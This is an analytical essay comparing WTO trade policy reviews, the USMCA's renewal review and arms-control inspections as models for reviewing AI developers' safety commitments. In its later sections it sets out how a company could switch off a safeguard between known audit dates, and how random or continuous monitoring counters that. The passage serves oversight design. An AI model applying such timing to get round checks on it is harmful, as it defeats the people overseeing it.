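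Suppose a government subsidises solar panels made with local parts. In a review, its officials can explain who receives the money and why, because their answers don't lead to a ruling. If they had to explain the scheme to a panel of judges, their lawyers would tell them to say as little as possible. A review also lets a small country ask a large one about the subsidy without starting a legal fight it can't afford.

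This protection is incomplete because the WTO publishes the answers, and a rival can learn from them how the subsidy works and where to look for evidence. The separation also weakens the review, because a government faces no formal consequence for an evasive answer.

### India's review from start to finish

India's eighth review took place in July 2026 and covered the five years to the end of 2025. Work on it began in June 2025. Prokerala's *India's trade policy review at WTO slated for July 21 and 23* (2026) reports that India's commerce department consulted more than 100 ministries, departments and organisations over 14 months.

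India's review was based on two reports. The Indian government wrote one about its own policies, and the WTO's permanent staff, the Secretariat, wrote the other on its own responsibility, using information from the government and other sources. A Secretariat team visited New Delhi in early April, and an official quoted in Daily Excelsior's *WTO likely to release India's trade policy review report in July* said India would also give its views on the Secretariat's report. India could therefore point out mistakes in that report but did not control its text.

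Forty-four members then sent India 1,094 written questions. *Trade: WTO review underscores India's systemic role amid policy concerns* (Kanth, 2026) reports that India had answered 700 of them before the meeting. According to the news agency IANS (2026), the chair nevertheless thanked India for its timely responses to all "advance written questions". The roughly 400 questions not answered by then probably arrived too late to count as advance questions.

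The members met on 21 and 23 July, which gave the Indian delegation a day in between to prepare replies. Every member can attend, because the body that conducts the reviews is the WTO's General Council under another name, and 68 members spoke at India's review. A discussant opens the debate and, according to the WTO's *The Trade Policy Review Body (TPRB)*, does not speak for a government. The discussant for India's review was Brazil's ambassador, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, who argued that India's development plans had "systemic significance" because of the country's size, growth and influence.

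The chair, Ambassador Nella Pepe Tavita-Levy of Samoa, closed the meeting by summarising the concerns. She put predictability and transparency first, and mentioned abrupt tariff changes, unexpected export restrictions and complex licensing. Many members had also asked how India governs AI. India relies on voluntary guidance.

Annex 3 requires the WTO to publish both reports and the minutes promptly after a review. According to an older WTO page, the minutes and the questions and answers come out about six weeks later, which would mean early September for India. On 10 September, as India prepared to host a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, Business Standard's *As India hosts Brics, partners seek more predictable trade regime* (2026) used the review to show that fellow members China, Indonesia and Brazil wanted fewer barriers to the Indian market.

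### How members pressed India

Members repeatedly raised India's Quality Control Orders, which bar the sale of certain products in India unless they meet specified standards. The EU (2026), which submitted 75 questions, complained of an "ever-expanding number" of these orders and of Indian standards that differ from international ones. Other concerns included delays in factory visits and too little recognition of foreign laboratories. A foreign manufacturer whose goods already met an international standard might still have to wait for an inspection before selling them in India.

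India's commerce secretary, Rajesh Agrawal, replied that the orders "are intended to achieve legitimate public policy objectives", according to The Tribune's *India concludes WTO Trade Policy Review*. This did not answer much of the criticism, because an order can have a legitimate purpose, such as keeping dangerous appliances off the market, and still require inspections that take far too long.

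Many members also used the review to make a new request, urging India to lift its objection to adding an investment agreement to the WTO's rules. India had blocked the addition earlier in 2026. Members could not force India to agree, but the chair could report their request because her summary did not need India's consent. At the 2026 conference on the nuclear treaty, by contrast, the president had no agreed document to publish after Iran and the United States failed to settle one paragraph.

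### What Japan answered and what it avoided

Japan's review in May 2026 shows more clearly how candid governments are. *Questions for Japan About Its Trade/Investment Deals with the Trump Administration* (2026), a blog post on trade law, reproduces written exchanges about Japan's 2025 deal with the United States.

Some answers were informative. China asked when Japan would lower tariffs for the United States and whether other members would get the same treatment. Japan replied that it had made no tariff concessions and that the deal was not legally binding. Japan and the United States had also announced that American cars would qualify for Japanese subsidies for clean vehicles. When China asked a second time about these subsidies, Japan confirmed that cars made in other countries could qualify too.

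The Secretariat's report helped China ask more precise questions. It described how Japan and the United States would divide the cash from Japan's planned investments of up to $550 billion in the United States. They would share it equally up to a set amount, after which the United States would take 90%. China quoted these terms and asked what they meant for Japanese investors. Japan explained that the equal split would last until the Japanese side had received enough to cover the principal and interest, and gave reasons for the larger American share afterwards.

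Japan was much less forthcoming about rice. It had promised to buy 75% more American rice within an existing import quota. China asked five questions about this, including how much of the quota went to the United States. Japan repeated the same passage about competitive tenders in each reply. It added that it had created no extra quota for American rice, but it never said how much of the existing quota went to the United States.

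Japan also refused to tell Russia whether it had notified the WTO of an earlier trade agreement with the United States, saying it would not conduct "business-as-usual" with Russia during the war in Ukraine. China had asked nearly the same question and got a vague reply. The dispute over Ukraine had prevented any agreed outcome at the 2022 nuclear conference, but in this review it left only one question unanswered.

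### Larger traders face more frequent reviews

Annex 3 ties the frequency of reviews to a member's share of world trade, because large traders have more effect on other members. According to KEI, members amended the annex in July 2017 to lengthen the intervals between reviews from the start of 2019.

| Rank by share of world trade | Interval before 2019 | Interval since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| First four (now the EU, the United States, China and Japan) | 2 years | 3 years |
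| Next 16, including India | 4 years | 5 years |
| All others, with a longer interval possible for the least developed countries | 6 years | 7 years |

Workload was probably the reason for the change. The WTO had 164 members in 2017. With the EU and its member states counted as one, the old intervals would have required about 25 reviews a year, and the new ones require about 21.

Because a government can suddenly change course during the three or more years between reviews, the annex also provides for some review in between. Members have to submit brief reports when their trade policies change significantly, and update their statistics every year. The review body can also ask a member to bring its next review forward if a change may seriously affect its trading partners, but it cannot require this event-triggered review.

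The WTO's director-general also reports regularly on trade across the whole membership, and the review body uses these reports for a yearly overview. For example, a WTO monitoring report covering the year to October 2025 found that AI-related goods had recently accounted for nearly half of the growth in trade, although they made up less than a sixth of merchandise trade. Members can learn from such reports about a change that affects them all long before their next individual reviews.

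The annex also required that, within five years of the WTO's creation, there be a first appraisal of how the mechanism itself was working. It let the review body or the ministerial conference decide when to hold later ones.

### The American review is a year late

The United States had its last review in December 2022, so under the three-year rule the next was due in December 2025. It is scheduled for 16–18 December 2026, according to *WTO: US trade policy review set for December amid key reform debates* (Kanth, 2026). Kanth says it was originally due in 2024, but that date follows the two-year interval that applied before 2019. Japan's review was on time, three years after its previous one, and India's was about six months late.

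The United States took part in other countries' reviews despite the delay in its own. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) lists statements at the reviews of Guatemala and Vanuatu in late 2025 and The Gambia in February 2026. The statement on Vanuatu came in the same month that the US review was due.

The Trump administration has changed American trade policy drastically since the last review, through new tariffs and bilateral deals. Annex 3 allows an early review after changes of this kind, but other members have had to wait four years to question the United States in this forum. The annex sets no penalty for a late review. One trade envoy told Kanth that everyone might bombard the Americans with questions in December, such as when they will notify the WTO of their deals.

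### Whether reviews change policy

On 20 July 2026, the day before its review began, India formally accepted the WTO's agreement on fisheries subsidies. The EU and the chair welcomed this at the meeting. The date suggests that Indian officials wanted good news for the review, although they may well have accepted the agreement that year anyway.

The Indian think tank NatStrat compared the 2021 and 2026 reviews of India. Before the 2021 review, India's average tariff on other WTO members' goods had risen from 13% to 14.3% in six years, and members complained about the increase and the uncertainty. NatStrat considers the 2026 review more positive.

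Comparing two reviews of one country cannot show that the first caused the improvement. India also negotiated trade agreements in those years, including one with the EU, which calls it India's most ambitious so far on tariffs. The EU could offer India better access to its market in return for lower tariffs, whereas reviewers could offer only criticism and advice.

Some complaints about India recurred, which is less encouraging. Members raised uncertainty about tariffs in 2021, and the chair listed abrupt tariff changes among their main concerns in 2026. Members also still criticized India's record of notifying the WTO of its measures, and the EU asked India to report its subsidies on time. If reviews have any direct effect, it should appear first in notifications, because a government can notify the WTO of a policy without giving it up.

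The United States has been no easier to influence. At its 2022 review, most members raised the deadlock over the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, and hoped for a fully working dispute system by 2024. In August 2026, envoys were still asking when the United States would address the deadlock.

A better test would be difficult because every member undergoes reviews, leaving no unreviewed group to compare them with. Researchers could instead compare the countries ranked just above and just below twentieth place in world trade. These trade similar amounts, but the higher-ranked countries undergo a review every five years and the others every seven. If the higher-ranked countries notified their subsidies more punctually, more frequent reviews might be the reason. But so few countries are near the cutoff that one unusually diligent trade ministry could change the result.

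### Reviewing the largest AI developers most often

The WTO's rule is appealing for AI because a reviewer with limited staff should spend more time on OpenAI than on a small business that only builds applications on OpenAI's models.

Trade share suits the WTO because governments already publish trade statistics and a large trader's decisions affect more people abroad. Mishra (2026) argues in *India's rising market power reshapes global debate over its trade policies* that other countries now judge India by a stricter standard for this reason. The figures only partly support this argument. The number of members that spoke at India's review rose from 53 in 2021 (Government of India, 2021) to 68 in 2026, but the number of written questions grew only slightly, from just over 1,050.

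No single measure does the same job for AI developers, since each could miss a company that deserves close attention.

| Measure | Advantage | A developer it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | Accountants already check it | A small company whose model is unusually good at hacking |
| Number of users | It shows how many people a faulty model could reach | A company that keeps its strongest model for internal use |
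| Computing power used in training | The EU already uses it as a threshold | A company that has found a more efficient way to train |
| Results of capability tests | They are closest to the danger itself | A company whose testers failed to draw out what its model can do |

A developer's revenue or computing power could determine how often it is normally reviewed, and a worrying test result or serious incident could trigger an earlier review. Reviewers would need the power to enforce the earlier date, because otherwise a developer could delay it. The largest developers would be the hardest to hurry, as the United States has been at the WTO.

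A ranking also fixes the size of the top group, which at the WTO is always four members. If seven developers had similarly dangerous models, with a top group of four, three of them would be reviewed less often for no good reason. A threshold would cover all seven, but each company that crossed it would add to the reviewers' workload.

The intervals would have to be much shorter. Anthropic revises its safety policy so often that a review every three years would miss most of what it was meant to check. A reviewer could assess the leading developers every six months and the others once a year, but neither the reviewer nor the developers could then spend 14 months preparing.

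AI reviewers could copy the two-report procedure more easily than the timing rule. If the OECD's staff wrote a short independent report to accompany each leading developer's own report under the Hiroshima Process, governments could use it to ask specific questions, as China did with the Secretariat's report on Japan. A company could still answer several questions with the same paragraph, but readers of the published answers would see the repetition.

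## The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement: a review tied to an expiry date

The review of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) determines how long the agreement will last, whereas a WTO review leaves a member's rights and obligations unchanged, however badly it goes. The USMCA replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) on 1 July 2020 and lets most goods move between the three countries without tariffs. It expires on 1 July 2036 unless all three governments agree to continue it. At the first review, in July 2026, Mexico and Canada wanted a new term, but the United States declined.

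### What happens if one government declines

Article 34.7, in the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023), gives the agreement a term of 16 years. On the agreement's sixth anniversary, the three countries' trade ministers jointly review how it is working and decide on any action. This is mainly an adequacy review, but it is also a renewal review because each head of government has to state in writing whether their country wants to extend the agreement for another 16 years.

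| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| All three governments confirm at the six-year review | A new 16-year term, with the next review within six years |
| At least one does not confirm | The agreement stays in force, and the ministers hold a joint review every year |
| All three confirm later, at a yearly review or at any other time | A new 16-year term, with reviews every six years again |
| All three never confirm | The agreement expires on 1 July 2036 |

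According to *USTR Announces USMCA Review Public Hearing and Comment Opportunities*, a summary by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, an extension in 2026 would make the term run to 2042. The words "extended for another 16 years" could also mean that 16 years are added to the end of the original term, which would move the expiry to 2052. The governments have not yet had to settle which reading is correct.

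Declining to renew is much milder than withdrawing. Under a separate article, a government can leave the USMCA six months after giving written notice, and the agreement continues between the other two. If the United States had given notice on 1 July 2026, it would have been out by January 2027. Because it only declined to renew, companies in all three countries kept their rights under the agreement.

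A government may recommend actions to the ministers at least one month before the six-year review, which gives the other governments some time to prepare. Canada sent its recommendations on 1 June 2026, exactly a month ahead.

US law adds earlier deadlines for the US government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) must invite public comments at least 270 days before a review. At least 180 days before a six-year review, USTR must also report to Congress on how the agreement is working, what USTR will propose and whether it favours an extension. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, reported in closed briefings in December 2025 and published only his opening remarks, although some members of Congress had wanted a written report.

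### From five years to sixteen

The first Trump administration at first proposed a much shorter life for the agreement, with the president deciding after five years whether to continue it. An American official argued at the time that this would keep trade agreements from becoming outdated, because it takes "a fair amount of political pressure" to bring governments together to work on them. Canada and Mexico objected that companies would not invest if the rules might disappear so soon. Some members of Congress and much of American business had the same worry.

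The governments compromised on a 16-year term with a review in the sixth year. Investors would have at least ten years' warning before the agreement expired, and the United States would still have a regular chance to demand changes. No earlier American free trade agreement had such a clause.

The compromise also made it easier for a president to decline an extension. A president who let the agreement lapse after five years under the original proposal would have faced the reaction of American exporters almost immediately. Article 34.7 allows a president to decline in the sixth year and leave the consequences to whoever is in office ten years later.

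### The review of July 2026 and the talks since

The ministers met online on 1 July 2026. Greer announced afterwards that the United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form", citing its shortcomings and American trade deficits with both neighbours. He confirmed that the agreement remained in force.

Negotiations with Mexico had already begun. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) lists rounds in late May and mid-June, on subjects including steel, agriculture, labour and the rules for whether a car counts as North American. A third round followed in July. In early December, the two governments were working on an interim deal to reduce American tariffs on Mexican steel, aluminium and cars. Infobae's *Sheinbaum y Trump podrían firmar un acuerdo comercial el 14 de diciembre* (2026), citing Politico's anonymous sources, reported that the governments hoped to sign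 it at the G20 summit in Florida.

This deal would not renew the USMCA. President Claudia Sheinbaum said on 4 December that the deal was separate from the review, which had to involve all three countries (The Rio Times' *Mexico Tariff Deal Won’t Replace Trade Pact* (2026)).

Canada has made less progress. Its tariff talks with Washington collapsed on 21 August, and the United States imposed 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed last-minute American demands, while Greer accused Canada of going back on its commitments. The talks resumed in November, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. Canada's chief negotiator, Janice Charette, said on 2 December that an interim agreement might be possible, according to CityNews' *Trade negotiator says interim deal possible after U.S. midterms sent clear message* (2026). President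 Trump had threatened to raise tariffs on Canadian cars and parts to 50% on 1 January 2027 but had not yet issued the order.

Preparations for the first yearly review have also begun. In early October, USTR invited comments on the agreement, with a deadline of 12 January 2027. Uno TV's *México y EE. UU. mantienen negociación del T-MEC* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the expected date of the review, which fits the 270-day rule. The agreement sets no date or format for the yearly reviews, and the Congressional Research Service noted in late September that the governments had not announced either.

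El Financiero's column *T-MEC* (2026) compares the two American notices and finds that the new one drops the request for ways to promote balanced trade and economic alignment with Mexico and Canada. The column takes this as a sign of a harder American line. That may be reading too much into one deleted phrase, since the notice still includes a question about how to strengthen North American competitiveness.

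### Who pays while the question stays open

The United States lost very little by declining to extend the agreement on 1 July. Its exporters kept their access to both markets, and it can reverse the decision at any time. *Trump Administration Decides Not To Extend USMCA for Another Term* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, suggests that the administration is unlikely to reconsider soon because it may feel too little economic pressure, and that much will depend on how many concessions Canada and Mexico are willing to make.

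The long-term cost to the United States could be large, since Mexico and Canada together buy about a third of American goods exports (Blanco 2026, *What ‘Not Renewed’ Means*). But most of it would come in 2036, and a government that expects to leave office in January 2029 has little reason to worry about it. That may change as expiry approaches and American companies start asking what will happen to their factories and customers.

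Companies have to think about 2036 much sooner. Suppose a manufacturer is deciding in January 2027 whether to build a medical devices plant in Mexico. The plant would take three years to build and need ten years of duty-free sales to repay its cost. It would open in January 2030, only six and a half years before the agreement expired. An extension to 2042 would have given it twelve and a half years. The refusal could therefore stop the project without changing any tariffs, unless the owners were willing to bet on a later extension.

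The United States has used the review in bargaining. NPR's *U.S.-Canada trade talks collapse minutes before deadline for tariffs to take effect* (2026) quotes Greer's list of the benefits Canada would have received from the failed August deal, which included lower tariffs and "the announcement of formal" USMCA negotiations. Canada would have had to make concessions just to start talks that Mexico had begun in May, with no promise of an extension.

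Mexico's experience suggests that a reluctant partner can keep adding requests. The United States first listed 54 complaints about Mexico's non-tariff trade barriers, and Sheinbaum said in September 2026 that the number had risen to almost 90. On 27 November she said that about 90 had been resolved, some because Mexico had persuaded the United States that they were domestic matters (The Rio Times' *Mexico Says 90 US Trade Disputes Are Settled* (2026)). Mexico has also agreed to screen foreign investment in sensitive industries and to monitor steel and aluminium imports more closely. By 4 December, it had neither a new term nor a signed deal on tariffs.

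It is hard to say how many of these concessions resulted from Article 34.7. Mexico most urgently wants to reduce tariffs that already cost its exporters money, and it might have offered much the same even if the USMCA had no expiry date. The refusal to renew probably added some pressure, but the tariffs seem to have added more.

### The missing figures on investment

No public estimate seems to isolate the effect of the refusal on investment, although there are plenty of warnings. Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026), for example, plausibly predicts that companies may hesitate to invest and that the United States could use the yearly reviews to demand concessions.

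Most of the available figures do not measure how the review has affected investment. Blanco reports that American direct investment in Mexico grew by 44% between 2020 and 2024, so the prospect of a review did not deter investors altogether, but these figures end well before the United States declined to renew. Mexico's exports to the United States reached a record $419 billion in the first eight months of 2026, but a factory built in 2019 can export more than ever in 2026 even if its owner has just cancelled an expansion.

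Tariffs make the figures even harder to interpret. They have hurt some industries directly, and the Bank of Canada warned in April 2026, before the review, that tariffs on particular sectors were damaging the Canadian economy, according to Global News' *U.S. wants to accommodate Canada on sectoral tariffs, Trump trade czar says*. But American tariffs on the rest of the world may have helped Mexico, because about 88% of its goods exports to the United States avoid them by meeting the USMCA's rules. A rise or fall in total investment could reflect either effect.

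Researchers could better judge whether the agreement's 2036 expiry date discourages investment by looking at industries without special tariffs of their own. If companies there postponed factories that take fifteen years to pay off but kept buying machines that pay off in three, concern about the expiry date would be a likely reason.

Even a new term would have removed only part of the uncertainty. The August tariffs apply to Canadian goods whether or not they qualify for duty-free treatment under the USMCA, according to Reuters' *US-Canada trade talks collapse, triggering 50% Trump tariffs*. An exporter of hockey sticks would have to pay them even if all three governments had renewed the agreement in July.

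### The case for an expiry date

Defenders of Article 34.7 cite the history of NAFTA. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) recounts that Congress largely stopped paying attention to NAFTA after approving it, except when disputes arose. Public criticism continued, and by 2016 both main presidential candidates wanted to renegotiate it. Robert Lighthizer, who negotiated the USMCA for the first Trump administration, argued that a review would give Congress more oversight than it has over "eternal" agreements. On this view, governments that must regularly defend an agreement are more likely to fix it before voters turn against it.

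By 2026, governments, businesses and experts had suggested updating the agreement's rules on digital trade and AI, critical minerals, labour complaints and dispute settlement. The approaching review made USTR collect comments, hold three days of hearings and brief Congress, which it might not otherwise have done.

Many of these subjects then got less attention than tariffs, migration, fentanyl and border security. Brookings accepts that these are proper subjects for negotiation but points out that the governments could have discussed them elsewhere. It still considers the first review a procedural success and thinks the clause needs more discipline, not a new design. That may be optimistic, because the expiry date encourages governments to bring other disputes into the review. A government that can withhold something its neighbours badly want has little reason to discuss only rules of origin.

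The defenders are right that a fixed date forces officials to prepare. But a review date alone would have allowed most of the preparation in 2025 and 2026, and WTO members prepare without any threat of expiry. The expiry date adds pressure to make concessions, mainly on the governments that most want the agreement to continue.

### Who would refuse to renew an AI accord?

The White House Accord has no reported expiry date, but a future agreement might have one. Suppose three AI developers promise to test their models before internal use and to give an outside auditor access to the results. Their accord lasts six years, with a review after two. It continues past the sixth year only if all three agree. Otherwise, they meet every year until it expires.

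At the first review, two of the companies want to renew. The third complains that the audits delay each model by a month, and declines. For the next four years its competitors remain bound by the accord, so it loses nothing by waiting. Meanwhile, it can make its signature conditional on shorter tests or a less inquisitive auditor.

The company that would mind expiry least gains from refusing, and it need not be the largest. A small developer with little reputation to lose might be in a stronger position than a market leader whose customers expect audits, although a leader confident of winning an unregulated race could also risk refusing. The companies most worried about safety would have to offer the most. The auditor would face the same problem as the medical devices manufacturer and would be reluctant to train specialists for work that might soon end. If the accord did expire, much of the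 harm would fall on people who had no part in negotiating it.

Now suppose the tests and audits continue until all three companies agree on a replacement. The third company can still refuse, but its refusal no longer puts the safeguards at risk. To get shorter audits, it has to persuade the others that shorter ones would be good enough.

A different company might then block every update to keep its advantage, if its newest agents fell outside the wording of the tests. Companies that wanted stricter tests could not threaten to let the accord lapse, much as states without nuclear weapons lost that threat when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent. An accord that does not expire is probably still better for AI safeguards, because an outdated test usually catches more than no test.

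The third company could also threaten to leave. A withdrawal clause like the USMCA's would keep it bound for six months and leave the accord in force between the other two. The company would have to announce its departure, whereas under an expiry date it could end everyone's safeguards by never signing an extension. Getting companies to join an accord with no expiry date would be harder, since a company that might accept audits for six years may refuse to accept them indefinitely.

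## Fixed dates, triggers and continuous monitoring compared

Intervals between reviews of AI, arms control and trade commitments range from three months to seven years. Many arrangements also have triggers for an earlier review or some standing monitoring.

| Case | Interval | Triggers | Standing monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pledges to governments | One deadline after Seoul and one set of dates under the White House Accord, with no repeat | None | Companies' internal controls, under the Accord |
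| Anthropic's policy | 3–6 months for Risk Reports, about a year for the outside check of procedure | A model that Anthropic considers significantly more capable or riskier | Internal only |
| EU code of practice | 6 months for some Model Reports, 12 months for frameworks, 2 years for the code | Serious incidents, changed risks, other grounds for doubt | By the companies, after release |
| International AI reporting and dialogue | Yearly updates encouraged (Hiroshima Process), yearly report and meeting (UN) | US–China incident channel, with no published terms | None |
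| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 years | None | Inspections of civilian nuclear material, but not of disarmament |
| New START (until 2026) and the Chemical Weapons Convention | 6 months for New START data, about 5 years for chemical weapons conferences | A request from either side (New START), any party's proposal to change the lists of chemicals | Inspections, and notifications within days under New START |
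| WTO trade policy reviews | 3, 5 or 7 years | The review body can ask for an earlier review | Yearly statistics and reports on major policy changes |
| USMCA | 6 years, or yearly after a refusal to extend | None | None in the review clause |

AI companies review themselves more often than states review the older treaties. But only the arms control agreements send inspectors between reviews.

### Why governments limit how long agreements last

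In *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos reports that the typical agreement in a random sample from the United Nations' treaty collection has a limited duration. More than 80% of economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones. Such frequent use of end dates is surprising if governments make their promises more credible by restricting their own future choices.

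Koremenos's explanation is that governments often don't know how an agreement will divide its benefits until they have tried it. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) turns this idea into a mathematical model. Two governments sign an agreement with a known total gain, g. They expect the first to receive m and the second to receive g − m. The actual division differs from this by an amount e, which neither government knows when it signs and which stays the same while the agreement lasts. Their results also vary in every period for unrelated reasons, which Koremenos calls noise (u₁ and u₂). Compared with what each government would expect without an agreement, the results in any period are:

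- First government: m + e + u₁
- Second government: g − (m + e) + u₂

In Koremenos's example, two countries start a joint research project that will earn $25 billion, and they expect to benefit equally. The first country's economy then turns out $50 billion larger than expected. After one year, its government can't tell how much of the increase came from the project and how much from a good harvest. Over many years, good and bad harvests roughly cancel out, and the project's effect becomes clearer.

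If the agreement has an end date, the governments can use what they have learned to negotiate the next one. A country that gained more than expected can then take on a larger share of the burden. But renegotiation takes effort, so the expected benefit has to justify it. Koremenos predicts that governments will want an end date more when they are less certain how the benefits will be divided. They will want one less when outcomes are very noisy, because they would be renegotiating before they had learned much. If they do renegotiate, they should wait longer when there is more noise.

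The nuclear treaty's first 25 years fit this account. As late as 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, which Germany and Italy said they could not accept. States without nuclear weapons did not know how seriously the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament or which countries would join. Japan's nuclear industry worried that inspectors might require it to shut down plants. The 25-year trial period gave these states time to find out before deciding whether to make the treaty permanent.

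In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) tested the theory on a random sample of agreements and found that limited durations were more common where governments faced more uncertainty and were more risk-averse, and less common where limits had greater drawbacks. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions also influence how long governments want an agreement to last. For example, the companies that made the 2023 White House AI pledge meant it to last only until regulation replaced it.

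Koremenos's two predictions conflict for AI safety commitments. Nobody knows how a commitment will affect the companies that sign it, which favours a short term, but its results are also very noisy, which favours a long one. Three years without a catastrophe might mean that the promised tests worked, or that the models were never dangerous enough to cause one. If the noise is independent from year to year, doubling it quadruples the number of years needed to average it out to the same precision. A yearly review can establish whether a company ran its tests, but learning whether the tests prevented any harm may take much longer.

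AI also differs from the model because each new generation may change a commitment's burdens and benefits, whereas the governments in the model are learning about an e that stays the same. Koremenos notes that governments facing repeated shocks may sign a series of short agreements. If there are too many parties to renegotiate easily, they may instead let an institution such as the International Monetary Fund adjust the terms. Three AI companies could probably manage a series of short accords, but the twenty companies that made the Seoul pledge might do better with a standing body.

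Koremenos also assumes, for simplicity, that the parties' bargaining power stays the same. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* drops this assumption and argues that a state that expects to become stronger gives something up by accepting terms that make it hard to leave. An AI developer that expected to pull ahead of its competitors might want a short commitment for the same reason, even if it already knew exactly how the commitment worked. The American refusal to extend the USMCA likewise seems to have had more to do with bargaining than with learning.

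Governments also reopen agreements without waiting for an end date. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, examined how arbitration affects investment treaties between two countries. They argue that governments renegotiate when they learn something new about the legal and political consequences of their promises. This is closer to an event-triggered review, since a lawsuit can come at any time.

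### How long a change can wait

Suppose a review covers the situation on fixed dates T months apart, and reviewers need d months to publish their findings. The public waits d months to read about a change that happens just before one of these dates, and T + d months if it happens just after. If changes are equally likely at any time, the average wait is T/2 + d months.

For Anthropic's Risk Reports, T can be six months and d can be 30 days. The August 2026 report covered the situation as of 15 July, and the next is due by 14 February 2027. If staff began using a new model on 16 July, the next scheduled report could appear almost seven months later.

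Anthropic's off-cycle duties may require it to publish an analysis sooner, but for a model that only its staff use, that depends on when Anthropic decides that the model is significantly riskier. Anthropic also promises to discuss in each Risk Report whether its decisions since the last report to use such models internally still seem reasonable. That helps readers judge the company, but the model may have been in use for months by the time the report appears.

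| Review | T | d | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, shortest interval | 3 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, longest interval | 6 months | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |
| The same, with an outside review as slow as METR's second | 6 months | 3.7 months | 6.7 months | 9.7 months |
| The EU code, if redrafting takes a year | 24 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |

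If the EU's AI Office reviewed its code every year but still took a year to redraft it, companies could wait two years for a necessary change. Shortening the interval between reviews by a month would cut that maximum wait by a month, but the average wait by only about two weeks. Redrafting a month faster would cut both by a month.

An event-triggered review has no fixed interval, but someone has to notice the event and act on it before the review can begin. The Novichok nerve agents were first publicly disclosed 26 years before anyone proposed listing them under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The formal listing procedure then took less than two years.

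### How much AI can change between reviews

A delay matters more when the technology is improving quickly. One common measure of progress is the length of tasks, in the time they take a skilled person, that an AI model can complete with a success rate of about 50%. METR found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates of the doubling time, including one by Anthropic, are closer to four months. Over t months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time in months.

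| Time between reviews | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |

Suppose the best models can handle one-hour tasks at the time of a review. By the next yearly review, models could handle a full working day's task at the faster rate, or a task of a little over three hours at the slower rate. Either way, the tests from the first review would probably be too easy by the second.

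Task length is not a measure of risk, however. A model that can work for eight hours is not eight times as dangerous as one that can work for one hour. It may have better safeguards or fewer users, or it may lack the skill an attacker needs. Risk can also rise suddenly while task length barely changes, for example if a model learns to complete the one step that had stopped amateurs from making a weapon. The table gives a rough idea of how quickly evidence about models goes out of date, but not of how much harm a late review would allow.

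A developer could schedule reviews by growth as well as by date. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, or after six months' worth of improvements made after training. Anthropic has used ninefold growth per year as an illustration of normal progress. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, it would take less than four months, so reviews would become more frequent without a change to the rule.

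### Breaches between known dates

These calculations assume that nobody times a change to avoid a review. Suppose reviewers check a company's safeguards every 1 January and 1 July. The company turns off an expensive safeguard on 15 January and restores it on 15 June. It has broken its promise for five months, but the safeguard is working on both review dates. Reviewers could still discover the breach from old records, if the records are complete and genuine.

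Game theorists call such problems inspection games and have studied them since the 1960s, at first mainly for arms control. If inspectors always come in July, the company can break its promise in spring. If the company always breaks it in spring, the inspectors should come then, and the company will switch to autumn. Neither side can safely be predictable, so the inspectors should choose dates at random.

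Suppose reviews come at random, on average once every six months, and the timing of one gives no information about the timing of the next. Mathematicians call this a Poisson process. An average of 5/6 of a review falls within any five-month period. The chance that none does is exp(−5/6), or about 43%, so the chance that at least one review falls within the breach is:

1 − exp(−5/6) ≈ 57%

Whether that is enough to deter a company depends on what it stands to gain and lose. At a 57% chance of detection, a breach is profitable on average if the gain from getting away with it is more than about 1.3 times the penalty for being caught. If the company cared only about the fine, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would therefore deter only breaches worth less than about $1.3 million. Damage to its reputation could be a much stronger deterrent.

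Random reviews are worse than regular ones at catching mistakes. If a safeguard fails by accident for five months, starting at a random time, a regular six-monthly review has an 83% chance of falling within that period. With random reviews at the same average frequency, the chance is 57%. The average wait for the next review also doubles, from three months to six, and there is a 14% chance of having no review for a whole year. A sensible schedule would keep the regular reviews and add a few surprise ones.

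The surprise reviews should not follow a quota too closely. If a company knew it would get exactly one review every half-year, it could relax after an early review until the next half-year began. Under New START's yearly quota, inspectors had a good reason to save some visits for the end of the year.

Reviewers can also miss a breach. If each review catches it only half the time, the overall chance of detection falls from 57% to 34%. Reviewing twice as often would restore it to 57%, but only if each review stayed as thorough. This supports Anthropic's complaint that testing every three months made its teams favour frequency over thoroughness. If halving the interval also halves each review's chance of finding a problem, the company does twice as many reviews without improving detection.

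Surprise inspections may also be less useful for software than for missiles. A country can't easily move a missile base in the day or two between an inspection team's notice and its arrival, but an AI company could restore a disabled filter in minutes. Inspectors would therefore need records that the company can't alter, and keeping such records is a limited form of continuous monitoring.

### The case against continuous review

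Continuous review would remove the gaps in which a company could hide a breach, but it takes a lot of staff time on both sides. Wasil and colleagues describe how the United States had a separate On-Site Inspection Agency under START I, whose staff trained and organised American inspectors and escorted the Russians who came to inspect American sites. A permanent evaluator at an AI company would likewise need the company's engineers to answer questions and explain unfamiliar systems, and the same engineers may be responsible for fixing the problems.

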